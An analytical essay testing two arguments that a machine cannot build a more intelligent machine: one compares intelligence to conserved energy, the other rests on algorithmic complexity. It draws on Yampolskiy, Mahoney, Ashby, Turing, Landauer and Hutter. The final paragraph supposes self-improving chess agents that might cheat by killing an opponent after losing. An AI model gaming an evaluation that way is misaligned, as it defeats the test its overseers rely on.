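# Can a machine produce a more intelligent machine? The conservation argument and the algorithmic-complexity argument

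## The two claims and where they come from

In recursive self-improvement, a system produces a better version of itself, which then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a book on self-reproducing automata published in 1966, John von Neumann proposed a critical size below which automata build ever poorer automata, and above which each can build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Roman Yampolskiy quotes both men at the start of his 2015 survey of the subject, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

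Two short arguments, both based on the intuition that nothing comes from nothing, conclude that a machine cannot produce a more intelligent machine. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put them in adjacent sentences of his 2015 conference paper *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). The first sentence gives the conservation argument: from "a physics perspective", intelligence is a computational resource, like time and space, so producing more of it is impossible for the same reason that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. The second gives the complexity argument, that "a Turing Machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity".

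### The terms

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it, and specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. For example, a machine needs two rules to add one to a number written in strokes. It moves right when it reads a stroke, and it writes a stroke and stops when it reads a blank. If it starts at the left end of three strokes, it leaves four. Whatever is on the tape when the machine stops is its output. A machine can "output a machine" in the sense that this output can be another machine's rule table.

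A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. If its tape holds the two rules above, written in an agreed code and followed by three strokes, it will also end with four strokes. A laptop running a downloaded program works the same way, except that its memory is finite.

The algorithmic complexity of a string x, written K(x) and also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. For example, a string of a million zeros is as long as a record of a million fair coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program for the zeros needs only the number one million, which fits in 20 bits, and an instruction to print that many zeros, so the string's complexity is tiny. For the coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the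 whole record. This follows from counting the programs. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one record in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

Using a different universal machine can change K by at most the length in bits of a translator between the two machines, which is the same for every string. Statements about K often allow for a fixed error of this kind, called an additive constant. The K of a machine is the K of its rule table written out as a string.

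K does not measure how intricate a thing looks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, gives the Mandelbrot set as an example in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). The set is a fractal with endless swirls, all defined by a very simple equation. One swirl can have a higher K than the whole set, because describing it takes extra bits to specify where it is.

A closed system receives no data or random bits from outside after it starts. A chess program that plays against itself in a sealed computer is closed. It stays closed even if it picks some moves using a pseudorandom formula with a fixed starting number, since the formula gives the same moves on every run. Connecting the program to a Geiger counter or letting it play strangers over the internet would make it open.

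Ability is how well a system does stated tasks within stated limits of time, memory and input. Suppose two programs multiply thousand-digit numbers without error, one in a second and the other in an hour. Only the faster program can do the task under a one-minute limit, but the two are equal if there is no time limit. "Ability" is a more exact substitute for "intelligence" and is close to what Yampolskiy means by intelligence, which he holds has no standalone value and exists only relative to the problems a system can solve. He also asks how anyone would rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Because ability is defined by the stated tasks, there may be no overall ranking.

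A supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, is a small example of recursive self-improvement (RSI) when applied to its own code. On the illustrative figures in Yampolskiy's survey, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. Each version produces a better one until the gains stop, so the process fits the definition above up to that point. Yampolskiy's own definition is stricter and excludes the supercompiler, because he reserves the term for a system that improves its own ability to improve, without diminishing returns.

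The meaning of RSI has not settled since. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that some people use the term whenever a model's capabilities feed back into improving models, while others require the feedback to be strong enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the most explosive end of that range, where AI helps with AI research and the resulting growth might be faster than any exponential. The definition matters here because a laboratory where AI systems write much of the code, while people gather new data and buy more chips, has RSI in the loosest sense but is far from a closed system.

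### What each claim would rule out

Yampolskiy applies the conservation argument to software that improves itself, but his reason is not specific to software. If producing more intelligence is impossible in the way that producing more energy is, then engineers, schools and natural selection cannot do it either. Every apparent gain would have to be a transfer that reduced intelligence somewhere else.

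The complexity argument is much narrower, and intelligence does not appear in it. Taken literally, it rules out a machine with a K of one million bits that prints, with no input, a successor with a K of two million. It allows a successor with the same or lower K that runs a thousand times faster or plays better chess. The conclusion that no machine can produce a more intelligent one requires a further premise, that a more intelligent machine must be more complex. Yampolskiy states something like this premise in passing in his survey, where he describes the open problem of the field as whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". He gives no argument there for the inference from "more capable" to "more complex".

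The meaning of "complex" also changes within the survey. In the later section on limits, Yampolskiy writes that more complex systems have more components and therefore need more matter, which treats complexity as the number of parts. A memory chip with a billion identical cells has many parts but a very low K.

### Two sentences among many obstacles

Neither claim is Yampolskiy's main case. In the conference paper's section on limits, he first calls the possibility of recursively self-improving software "unproven", then collects a wide range of objections. Some are physical, such as the ultimate limits that the speed of light and quantum noise place on computation. Some concern the problems themselves, since a program that already plays checkers perfectly cannot get better at it. Others come from logic, including Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide from a program's code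 whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. He also worries that harmless-looking bugs could accumulate over generations, and that a system could grow too complex to understand itself. He calls this last problem the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who lifted himself by his own bootstraps.

The two claims follow at the end of the same paragraph. Yampolskiy introduces the conservation argument with "Alternatively" and links the complexity argument to it with "Similarly." He cites nobody for the conservation argument, so it appears to be his own. It consists only of a comparison with perpetual motion, and he does not define a quantity of intelligence or state a law that would conserve it.

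Yampolskiy's conclusion is hard to square with the conservation argument. He again describes intelligence as a computational resource, but makes a weaker claim, that it may behave strangely at extremes and may have an upper limit, as speed does. He adds that present systems are probably very far from any such limit. He thinks the debate will probably stay open until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a working example. Anyone who considered the conservation argument a proof would already have that obstacle, so Yampolskiy seems to have been compiling a list without endorsing every item equally.

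### One line in a mailing-list post

The complexity argument has an earlier source. On 15 June 2008, Matt Mahoney posted a message titled *Is there a model for RSI?* to SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity (the prospect of runaway growth in machine intelligence). Mahoney (2008) wanted a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside information on how to improve. He excluded genetic algorithms because they select agents using an external fitness function that the agents did not choose.

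These terms nearly describe a closed system, but not exactly. If a programmer writes a fitness function into a sealed computer before the start, the function is inside the system, so the system is closed in the sense above. Mahoney would still exclude this system because the agents don't do the judging.

He then listed four arguments for RSI and four against. The arguments for it were human education (which he noted arguably isn't RSI), the growth of computing power under Moore's law, the ease of adding hardware, and a comparison between genes and brains. By his figures, about 10^7 bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn 10^9 bits of knowledge, a hundred times as much. The first argument against RSI was the line about Turing machines. The others were that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart, that no test exists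 for IQs above 200, and that there are no known non-evolutionary examples.

The complexity argument's only support in its source is that one line, which comes with no proof or reference. Mahoney was plainly sceptical, and ended by asking why, without a model, anyone should believe that humans are on the threshold of RSI. But he wanted an answer to that question, and offered the list to provoke one.

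Within a week, another member, Mark Nuzzolilo, had used the line as a premise in an argument, and Peter de Blanc had replied that it was incorrect as worded. McCabe (2008), who quotes that exchange, agreed with de Blanc and pointed to a similar but true theorem that allows for the complexity of the input and a small constant. In November, Yudkowsky addressed a more general argument, that a closed system cannot increase its complexity and so an AI could not grow up without rich data from the world. He rejected it as a non sequitur. The title of a later forum post, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, shows that the argument has since come back.

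Mahoney later built what he had asked for. In September 2008, in messages quoted in a reply by Denis (2008), he announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper defining recursive self-improvement (RSI). Two days later he was unhappy with the definition because it did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program with a goal. He wanted to specify that RSI uses no external information that was unavailable at the start. He would count books on how to write books, or computer-aided design of faster computers, but not machine learning, evolution or economic development. The process he doubted therefore excludes much of what people now call RSI in AI.

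Yampolskiy describes a later version of that paper, from 2010, in the same section as the two claims. He reports its proof that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This bound limits how fast complexity can grow, while the algorithmic-complexity claim a few paragraphs away rules out growth altogether. Yampolskiy does not comment on the difference.

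### A citation to the wrong post

The message that Yampolskiy's conference paper cites for the complexity argument does not contain it. The paper cites a message that Mahoney sent to the same thread on 20 June 2008, and the reference list in the publisher's record has the same date. That message does contain the point about solved games, with chess as the example.

Yampolskiy's longer survey has two separate entries for Mahoney's thread, and it correctly cites the message of 20 June for solved games and the message of 15 June for the complexity argument. The conference paper cites a single entry for both points. The two entries have the same author and title, so they were most likely merged when the reference list was cut from 118 entries to 58.

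The slip is minor, but it hides how little support the claim has. Yampolskiy introduces it with "it has been argued", so a reader will expect the cited source to contain an argument, but the correct post only asserts the claim.

### The inferences to test

The claims have to be judged by four inferences. The lack of a proof in 2008 and a wrong date in 2015 don't make them false.

Even if intelligence is a resource, the conservation argument also requires the total amount to be fixed, so that no process can increase it.

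Another idea is that a machine cannot give its successor anything it does not already have. Both arguments draw on it, and Mahoney states it outright when he writes that the agent "would already be that smart."

The complexity argument also depends on the assumption that a machine needs a higher K to do more, since otherwise a limit on K would not limit what the machine can do.

The last step has to extend a theorem about closed systems, which run without input, to real machines, which read, measure, and take in new data while they work.

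## Intelligence compared with energy, time and space

The perpetual-motion comparison takes up one sentence of Yampolskiy's paper, so anyone who wants to test it has to fill in the steps. The most natural reading is:

1. Intelligence is a computational resource, like time and space.
2. No process can increase the total amount of such a resource, just as no process can increase the total amount of energy.
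3. Therefore a system cannot produce more intelligence than it already has.

Yampolskiy states the first step and the conclusion. The second step is a guess at what connects them, because he appeals only to the preservation of energy.

### The physics behind the comparison

There is a good case for taking the comparison seriously, because every computation happens in a physical device, and physics limits what a device can do with its energy and matter. Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives two such limits. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible state can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. This limit rises with energy and is about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for one joule. The system can also hold at most S/(k ln 2) bits, where S is its thermodynamic entropy (a measure of how many microscopic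 arrangements are open to it) and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* expresses the memory limit in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a device's parts can vary, so roughly speaking, a device with more parts can hold more bits.

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two dips separated by a barrier, with the left dip standing for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, the machine has to leave the particle in the right dip wherever it started. Someone who knew that the particle was on the left could push it over the barrier and recover the energy as it rolled down the other side. But a computer has to apply the same push wherever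 the particle starts, and without friction no single push can leave it in the right dip in both cases. This is because the laws of frictionless mechanics also work in reverse, and the reversed motion would have to take the particle from one starting state to two different places, which is impossible. The machine therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

The minimum heat is kT ln 2 for each erased bit, where T is the absolute temperature. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, puts this at about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A web notebook entry, *Landauer's Principle* (2016), calls the result "somewhat disputed", but granting it here is fair because the conservation argument is strongest if it holds.

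Yampolskiy also writes that no change to a design is "strictly an improvement", because every change improves some things and worsens others. He argues that for some hard problems, better solutions will come only from more hardware. If all of this is right, a gain in intelligence always requires more matter, more energy or a loss of performance elsewhere, and a machine that got smarter without any of these would be much like a perpetual motion machine.

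The trade-off claim is too strong. A tic-tac-toe program can replace a losing move with a drawing one, at the same speed, without becoming worse at anything. The physical limits are much better established, but they only cap the amount of computation and set the minimum resources it requires. Lloyd's formulas cap the number of operations regardless of what those operations achieve, so a better algorithm can achieve more with the same number.

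Present machines are also a long way from these limits. Landauer wrote that his minimum was many orders of magnitude below the heat given off by any practically conceivable device. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) contrasts with the megawatt-hours used to train large AI models. At Landauer's minimum, 20 watts would be enough to erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits every second.

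### What a conservation law requires

*Conservation of Energy*, a chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, explains the idea with a child who has 28 indestructible blocks. His mother counts them every evening and always gets 28. One day she finds only 26, but the other two are outside the open window. Another day she finds 30, because a visiting friend left some of his own. When the boy won't let her open his toy box, she weighs it, subtracts the empty box's 16 ounces, and divides by three ounces per block. When he throws blocks into dirty bathwater, she works out how many from the rise in the water level. With a term for each hiding place, her sum always comes to 28.

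Physicists have formulas for heat, motion, gravity and the other forms of energy, and the total stays the same unless energy enters or leaves the system. So a conservation law requires a number that people can calculate for every form the thing takes, and a boundary where they can check what enters and leaves. Within that boundary, any loss in one place must exactly equal the gain elsewhere.

Proposed measures of intelligence don't work like measures of energy, time and space. The best-known formal measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent by its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. An agent π's score is the sum of 2^(-K(μ)) × V(μ, π) over all these environments μ, where K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity and V(μ, π) is how well the agent does in it. Perrier (2025) notes in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* that nobody can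 compute this score in practice, and replaces it with a weighted sum of scores on a finite list of tasks.

Both scores measure one agent at a time, and neither formula has a term that lowers one agent's score when another's rises. For example, a teacher doesn't get worse at multiplication when a child learns it.

The choice of scale is also partly arbitrary. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a chess program whose intelligence I rises towards 1, the score for perfect play, and then measures it by 1/(1 − I). Both scales put programs in the same order, but on the new one the score goes to infinity. A conservation law that held on the first scale would fail on the second. Suppose that two programs both start with a score of 0.5, and later one scores 0.8 and the other 0.2. The total on the original scale is 1 both times, but on the new scale it rises from 4 to 6.25. So anyone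 who claims that the total is conserved must first say which scale is right.

Hutter's measure has a maximum, but a maximum is different from a conservation law. No tic-tac-toe program can improve on perfect play, but a program that starts out playing badly can still reach it. Hutter notes that programs can easily learn perfect strategies for the game by playing it repeatedly, including against themselves.

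Information theory and search theory include proven results that take the form of conservation laws, but these concern other quantities, and Yampolskiy's sentence relies only on energy.

### Time, memory and power

The second step would fail even if intelligence were a resource like time and space, because neither is conserved. A program that runs for an hour uses an hour of computing time, and no other machine gains an hour as a result. If the computer sits idle, the hour still passes, and nobody can save it for later.

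"Space" here means memory, which programs can reuse. A program can write to the same memory cell thousands of times, and another program can use it afterward. The amount of memory in a sealed computer stays the same only because nobody adds a chip, and the world's total memory increases when factories make more chips.

Programmers can often trade these resources against each other. A program that stores a table of answers uses more memory but less time than one that computes them, and a longer program can sometimes run faster than a shorter one. But there is no fixed rate of exchange, and a better algorithm may save both time and memory.

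The comparison with perpetual motion also leaves out the power supply. A perpetual motion machine would have to deliver work with no energy coming in, while a real computer takes in electricity and gives off heat. In physics terms, a sealed computer with a power cable is closed but not isolated, because energy flows through it.

In Takahashi and Hayashi's energy balance for a learning machine, the energy the machine consumes equals the heat it gives off, plus any change in its internal energy, the work it does on the outside world, and the energy it stores for later. The equation has no term for what the machine has learned, so it balances whether a program in the sealed computer gets better or worse at tic-tac-toe.

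### Copying

Someone who sends a friend a program still has it, whereas the child who gives away a block has one fewer. Hutter expects that copying software agents would be as cheap and effortless as copying software and data is today. People would still have to pay to develop the agent and to store and run each copy.

Takahashi and Hayashi describe an idealised case in which copying information releases almost no heat. The environment contains a string of n bits, and a machine has n memory cells set to 0. The machine combines each cell with the matching bit of the string using exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the string is 1011, the memory changes from 0000 to 1011, and the string in the environment is still 1011. Repeating the step would return the cells to 0, so the step is reversible and Landauer's minimum doesn't apply. By working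 slowly enough, the machine can make the heat arbitrarily small. It gains up to n bits of information about its environment without removing any from it.

They use this example to warn about incomplete accounting, because it leaves out the resources needed to provide blank memory. Somebody had to prepare the memory cells, and a machine must erase them before reusing them, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. For a terabyte, that minimum is about 24 billionths of a joule. Erasing the cells uses energy, but the original keeps all its information.

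A thousand copies of a chess program are no better at chess than one, but this doesn't justify the second step of the conservation argument. If copies count towards total intelligence, copying raises the total. If they don't, intelligence doesn't add up across machines, and there is no total to conserve.

### More speed, more copies, more intelligence

Still, the defender is right that more copies of a machine are not the same as a more intelligent machine. Hutter discusses this distinction in detail and also distinguishes both from greater speed. He imagines a virtual world full of software agents and asks what would happen if it received more and more computing power.

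If the extra power speeds up the whole virtual world evenly, the agents' thoughts and surroundings speed up together, and the only change they could notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. If the extra power goes into adding more agents, each has no more computing power than before, and Hutter concludes that individual intelligence stays bounded even if the algorithms improve. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

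If the agents speed up and their surroundings don't, however, they have more time to think before each action. This should lead to better decisions, although limited information may restrict how much they can improve. Many search and planning algorithms also give better answers with more computing power. Hutter therefore thinks it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. He leaves open whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent. If ability is defined as what a program can do within a stated time limit, the answer depends on the limit.

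Speed alone may not be enough, though. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh argued in 2016 that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Hutter similarly writes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster.

These distinctions mean that easy copying and faster chips don't by themselves show that a machine can produce a more intelligent one. Hutter writes that an intelligence explosion with fixed computing resources "seems implausible", even with algorithmic improvements. His claim differs from the conservation argument because by an explosion he means rapid growth far beyond human level, and he doesn't appeal to any conservation law. If better algorithms can make an agent even slightly more intelligent on the same hardware, the amount of intelligence isn't fixed.

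### Not free and not possible

Most of the physical case for the conservation argument supports the claim that producing intelligence requires resources. The argument needs the much stronger claim that producing more of it is impossible. Engineers can spend energy, money and years on a design and end up with a better engine. A machine could also spend resources on improvements. Yampolskiy reports Hall's suggestion that an AI would do better to sell useful work and buy improved hardware than to try to improve itself directly.

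Perrier's formal link between energy and intelligence gives a price of this kind. He assumes that an agent's intelligence score I is at most αN, where N is the number of irreversible bit operations it performs and α is a constant that he compares to a yield, the useful intelligence from each operation. Since each of those operations costs at least kT ln 2, the agent's energy use must satisfy

E ≥ kT ln 2 × I/α.

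This is the minimum energy an agent with a given score can use. The agent can waste any amount more, whereas a conservation law would be an equation. The score can also rise with no increase in energy if α rises, which happens when the agent gets more out of each operation. Perrier writes that once the hardware is as efficient as physics allows, only a higher yield can further reduce the power needed per unit of intelligence.

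He also derives a limit on how much intelligence a system can gain per unit of energy when it changes its own structure. That result assumes such gains happen, and he adds that the new structure might save energy on later tasks. A follow-up, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), derives its minimum energy from the second law of thermodynamics. That law isn't a conservation law either, since it allows the entropy of an isolated system to grow but not shrink.

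Perrier's starting assumption is open to doubt. He bases it on the claim that planning merges possible futures and overwrites memory, which are irreversible operations. But Bennett showed how to convert any irreversible computer into a reversible one that saves the information it would otherwise throw away. Landauer had objected that such a machine would fill up with a record of its intermediate results. Bennett's machine avoids this by copying the answer and then running backwards to clear the record.

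A planner built this way could pass the same tests with almost no irreversible operations, yet for any fixed α, Perrier's inequality would limit its score to nearly zero. Perrier acknowledges that the link between irreversibility and intelligence is an assumption, and that it's unclear how far it generalises.

### A machine that runs on information

Ushveridze (2016), in *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?*, tries to treat thinking more literally as energy accounting. He describes an Autonomous Turing Machine, which has no power supply and moves over memory cells in search of information it can convert into energy.

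To show how this could work, Ushveridze represents a bit as a single atom in a cylinder of length L with a partition across the middle. The atom is in either the left half or the right half. If the machine knows that the atom is on the left, it can slide a piston in from the right through the empty half without meeting any resistance. It then opens the partition, and the atom pushes the piston back out. When the piston is at distance x from the left end, the force on it is kT/x, so the work it does between L/2 and L is

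kT × ∫ dx/x = kT ln 2.

This is the same amount of energy as Landauer's minimum, but here the machine gains it, from the heat of the surroundings. Afterwards the atom could be in either half of the cell, so the machine has used up the information and can't get energy from the same cell again.

The machine can do this only if it knows in advance where the atom is, so its income depends on how well it predicts. If 0s and 1s are equally common overall and the machine predicts each cell correctly with probability q, Ushveridze's formula for its average income per cell is

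kT ln 2 × [1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)].

With q = 0.5, which is no better than guessing, it gains nothing. With q = 0.9 it gains about 53% of the maximum, and with perfect prediction it gains all of it.

Some quantities in this model do stay constant. The machine can do all its computing with reversible gates that swap two bits if a third bit is 1. These swaps never change the number of 0s and 1s, but they can make a string much more useful. In Ushveridze's example, a jumbled string is sorted into a block of 1s followed by a block of 0s, which lets the machine extract almost the maximum energy. A fixed sequence of swaps will work on many different strings only if they share some pattern, and Ushveridze treats learning as finding such a sequence.

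The machine's energy varies because the machine is not isolated. Ushveridze compares it to a robot that crosses unknown terrain looking for fuel, which it burns and never returns. In the equations for the robot's path, the conserved quantity is what he calls "energy flow", which relates the robot's speed to the fuel available around it. He stresses that energy flow is distinct from energy and has different units.

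The closest thing to a measure of intelligence in the model is q, the accuracy of prediction, rather than the count of 0s and 1s or the energy flow, and q can increase. If the machine learns to predict with q = 0.9 instead of q = 0.6, the energy it gains from the same number of cells rises from about 3% of the maximum to 53%. The extra energy comes from heat in the surroundings, and no other machine has to become worse at predicting.

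## Whether a maker must already be as capable as what it makes

Someone who gives up the comparison with energy can still believe that a maker can't pass on more ability than it has, so its product can't surpass it. This belief, the maker principle, doesn't require the total amount of ability to stay constant.

### Older versions

René Descartes used a principle of this kind in 1641 to argue for God's existence in the third of his *Meditations*. He thought it obvious that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing, because the effect has nowhere else to get its reality from. Lee distinguishes this in *Descartes' Causal Principles* from a second principle, that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents. Descartes used this second principle to conclude that his idea of an infinite God must have come from God.

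Descartes, however, was ranking substances above their properties, and God above finite substances, rather than ranking things by ability. He gives this ranking just before the principle, in a passage reproduced by the study site SparkNotes. A machine that plays chess badly and one that plays brilliantly are both finite things, so on this scale the bad player could produce the brilliant one. The principle also refers to the "total" cause, which for a chess program that learns includes the games it has played and the computer it runs on. The programmer alone would therefore not have to match the program even if the principle did apply to ability.

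John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that unthinking matter could not produce a thinking being, just as nothingness could not produce matter. This is closer to the modern claim, but Locke was also arguing that God exists, and he was explaining where thought first came from. Even if only a thinking being can produce thought, it might still produce a being more intelligent than itself.

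Ada Lovelace applied a similar idea to computers in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine should not be expected to originate anything, but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people who deny that this can happen assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can know the rules of chess and every line of a chess program and still not know what move it will make.

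Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, challenged the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and letting experience turn it into a much more elaborate one. He anticipated the objection that a teacher who knew the machine's workings could choose lessons that built up a planned structure, which he considered almost as bad as hiding a man inside. So he wanted a schoolmaster who knew little about the workings to teach the machine, while the mechanic who built it would only keep it running.

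This arrangement would prevent the mechanic from building the finished ability into the machine, but the schoolmaster could still teach it his own. A sceptic could no longer use that explanation once the machine outplayed the schoolmaster. Turing expected machines to overtake people before long, but nobody had yet done the experiment he described.

### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), asked this question in a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He answered yes, provided that the designer builds the machine to use information from its own experience. According to the introduction to a reprint of his papers, his broader aim was to rebut the argument that the apparent design in the world proves the existence of God. That argument assumes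 that a machine can't show more design than its designer put in. Ashby replied that the true designer includes both the person who built the machine and the environment that sends it information.

The condition about experience matters because, as Principia Cybernetica Web explains Ashby's idea, a computer can be no better than its programmer if the programmer lists all the good moves, but it can overtake the programmer if it examines more alternatives, remembers what worked and decides faster. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already suggested that a chess computer "might well defeat the program designer". While the editors were preparing the reprint of Ashby's papers, a program beat the world backgammon champion.

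Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, states the maker principle as an objection to his own plans: a device can select only what its designer made it to select, "so it can do no more than he can." He compares this to the reasoning of a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine could amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because the coal releases far more energy when it burns than he uses to lift it into the furnace. Each stage conserves energy, but the amounts of energy in the two stages are largely independent.

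Ashby thought that intelligence could work the same way because he saw it as selection. Producing candidate answers is easy. He calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if someone reads their left and right turns as binary code, spell out a given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The hard part is discarding everything else, and people can delegate that, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve to separate out the stones.

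He also measured the gain in bits. In his example, he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to phone Green, which is a choice between two options, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, so his one-bit choice has led to a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

This example shows that a person can trigger a much larger selection than they make, but bits of selection are a poor measure of ability. Looking up a name in a directory selects from more options than choosing the better of two plumbers, yet it takes less skill. The secretary also depends on a directory someone else compiled, just as the stoker depends on coal.

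Ashby's stronger example is the Homeostat, a machine he built from four boxes of components that act on one another. Each box has a needle, and whenever the needles leave their central positions, the machine tries new internal settings until they return and stay there. Ashby chose this test and supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers. The machine found combinations that passed, though he hadn't worked out which would.

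Blind trial is hopeless for large problems, and Ashby devotes much of the paper to this. With a thousand components and a hundred options for each, there are 100^1000 combinations. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. How far a machine can exceed its designer therefore depends on whether the components of the problem can be tested separately.

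In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby replaced the maker principle with a limit that does not depend on who made the machine. He wrote that people can make machines as intelligent as they please, but that no machine or person can be more intelligent than their powers of "receiving and processing information" allow.

### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy tries to turn the maker principle into a formal proof in the paragraph after his two claims. Its steps are:

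1. Let R1 be a program that cannot solve some problem X.
2. Suppose R1 modifies its own code and can then solve X.
3. Any modification could be part of the process of solving X, so R1 could solve X after all.
4. This contradicts step 1, so R1 cannot produce such a modification.

The answer depends on what "can solve" means. It could mean that a program solves X within the stated limits using its current code (S), or that the program, or some later program it rewrites itself into, solves X (W).

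If step 1 means S, there is no contradiction. R1 fails with its present code, and the rewritten program, R2, succeeds. R1 can therefore solve X in the sense of W, which is consistent with step 1. If step 1 means W, the proof is valid but empty, because its conclusion, that no successor of R1 can solve X, is already part of step 1.

For example, suppose a program multiplies by repeated addition and can do a billion additions a second. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers could take it up to a trillion additions, or about 17 minutes. It also has a search routine that tries other short methods, compares their answers with repeated addition on small numbers, and adopts a faster method that agrees. If it finds ordinary long multiplication, it needs only 144 products of single digits, plus some adding and carrying. The new program can then meet a one-second limit that the old one can't, so the old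 program was already as capable only in the sense that it could multiply the numbers given unlimited time.

Yampolskiy describes the result as a proof that "intentional" recursive self-improvement is impossible, but none of its steps involves intention. The same steps would rule out improvement by a program that changed its code at random, though such a program could plainly produce a better version by luck. They would also imply that a child who can't read will never learn to read.

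W has some use, because a closed program always goes through the same series of rewrites, so its starting code determines which problems it will ever solve. But that code doesn't determine which problems the program can solve today, and the question of whether a machine can produce a more capable one compares abilities at two different times.

Yampolskiy adds that having the solution to a smaller version of a problem helps less than people expect, because for some classes of problem, re-optimising is provably as hard as optimising from scratch. That result concerns how much work hard problems take and doesn't show that a program can't find a better method.

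He also states the proof informally, saying that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent." In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls this version the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry. He also gives the example of a self-replicating strand of RNA in a tidal pool. A planet's whole future ecology may in some sense be implicit in the strand, but the ecology can do far more in a given time than the strand can.

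The joke is a good objection to the claim that every producer must be as capable as what it produces. A defender can reply that Einstein's mother didn't design him, and that he learned physics from other people. So the maker principle might still hold for deliberate design, where the maker has to know whether it has succeeded.

### How a parent could test a smarter child

Mahoney raised this version in his message of 20 June 2008. He required that a parent program alone judge its children, so the parent has to recognise a smarter child. Other members of the list had suggested tests such as winning an election or making a blockbuster film. Mahoney objected that these rely on the judgement of huge numbers of voters or filmgoers, who together are more intelligent than any individual, and he asked how anyone could test for intelligence greater than that of all humanity. Yampolskiy likewise considers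 testing for intelligence above one's own level an unsolved problem.

He also suggested that using tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check might get around the problem. His examples included proving theorems, finding a shorter program that outputs a given snapshot of Wikipedia, and factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes.

Factoring shows the gap between finding an answer and checking it. A simple program can factor 8,633 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until it reaches the 24th prime, 89, and finds that 8,633 = 89 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. For the product of two 1,000-digit primes, the check takes about a million single-digit multiplications by the school method, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Finding the factors by trying every prime in turn would take more than 10^990 divisions. Much better methods exist, but no known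 method makes a product of this size practical to factor on an ordinary computer.

A parent machine that can multiply but can't factor large numbers can still test whether a child machine can factor them. The parent picks two large primes, gives the child their product and deletes its record of the primes. If the child returns two numbers greater than 1 that multiply to the product, it has done something the parent couldn't do. The parent can check the answer by multiplying, without understanding how the child found it. This refutes the general claim that a judge must be as able as the candidate.

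Some abilities are hard to test. A factoring test picks out programs that can factor, but these may be useless at everything else. Proof checking applies much more broadly, since a simple program can check a formal proof in any branch of mathematics. But nobody has a quick mechanical check for a good novel or a wise economic policy. Self-play and training with automatic verifiers both rely on checking being easier than solving, so they suit some abilities much better than others.

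### Mahoney's objections to his own idea

Mahoney wasn't satisfied with this answer. He imagined an agent that makes a randomly modified copy of itself and plays chess against it, and the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. But a copy might cheat, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Even if nobody cheats, the agents may eventually solve chess, after which they can't improve at it.

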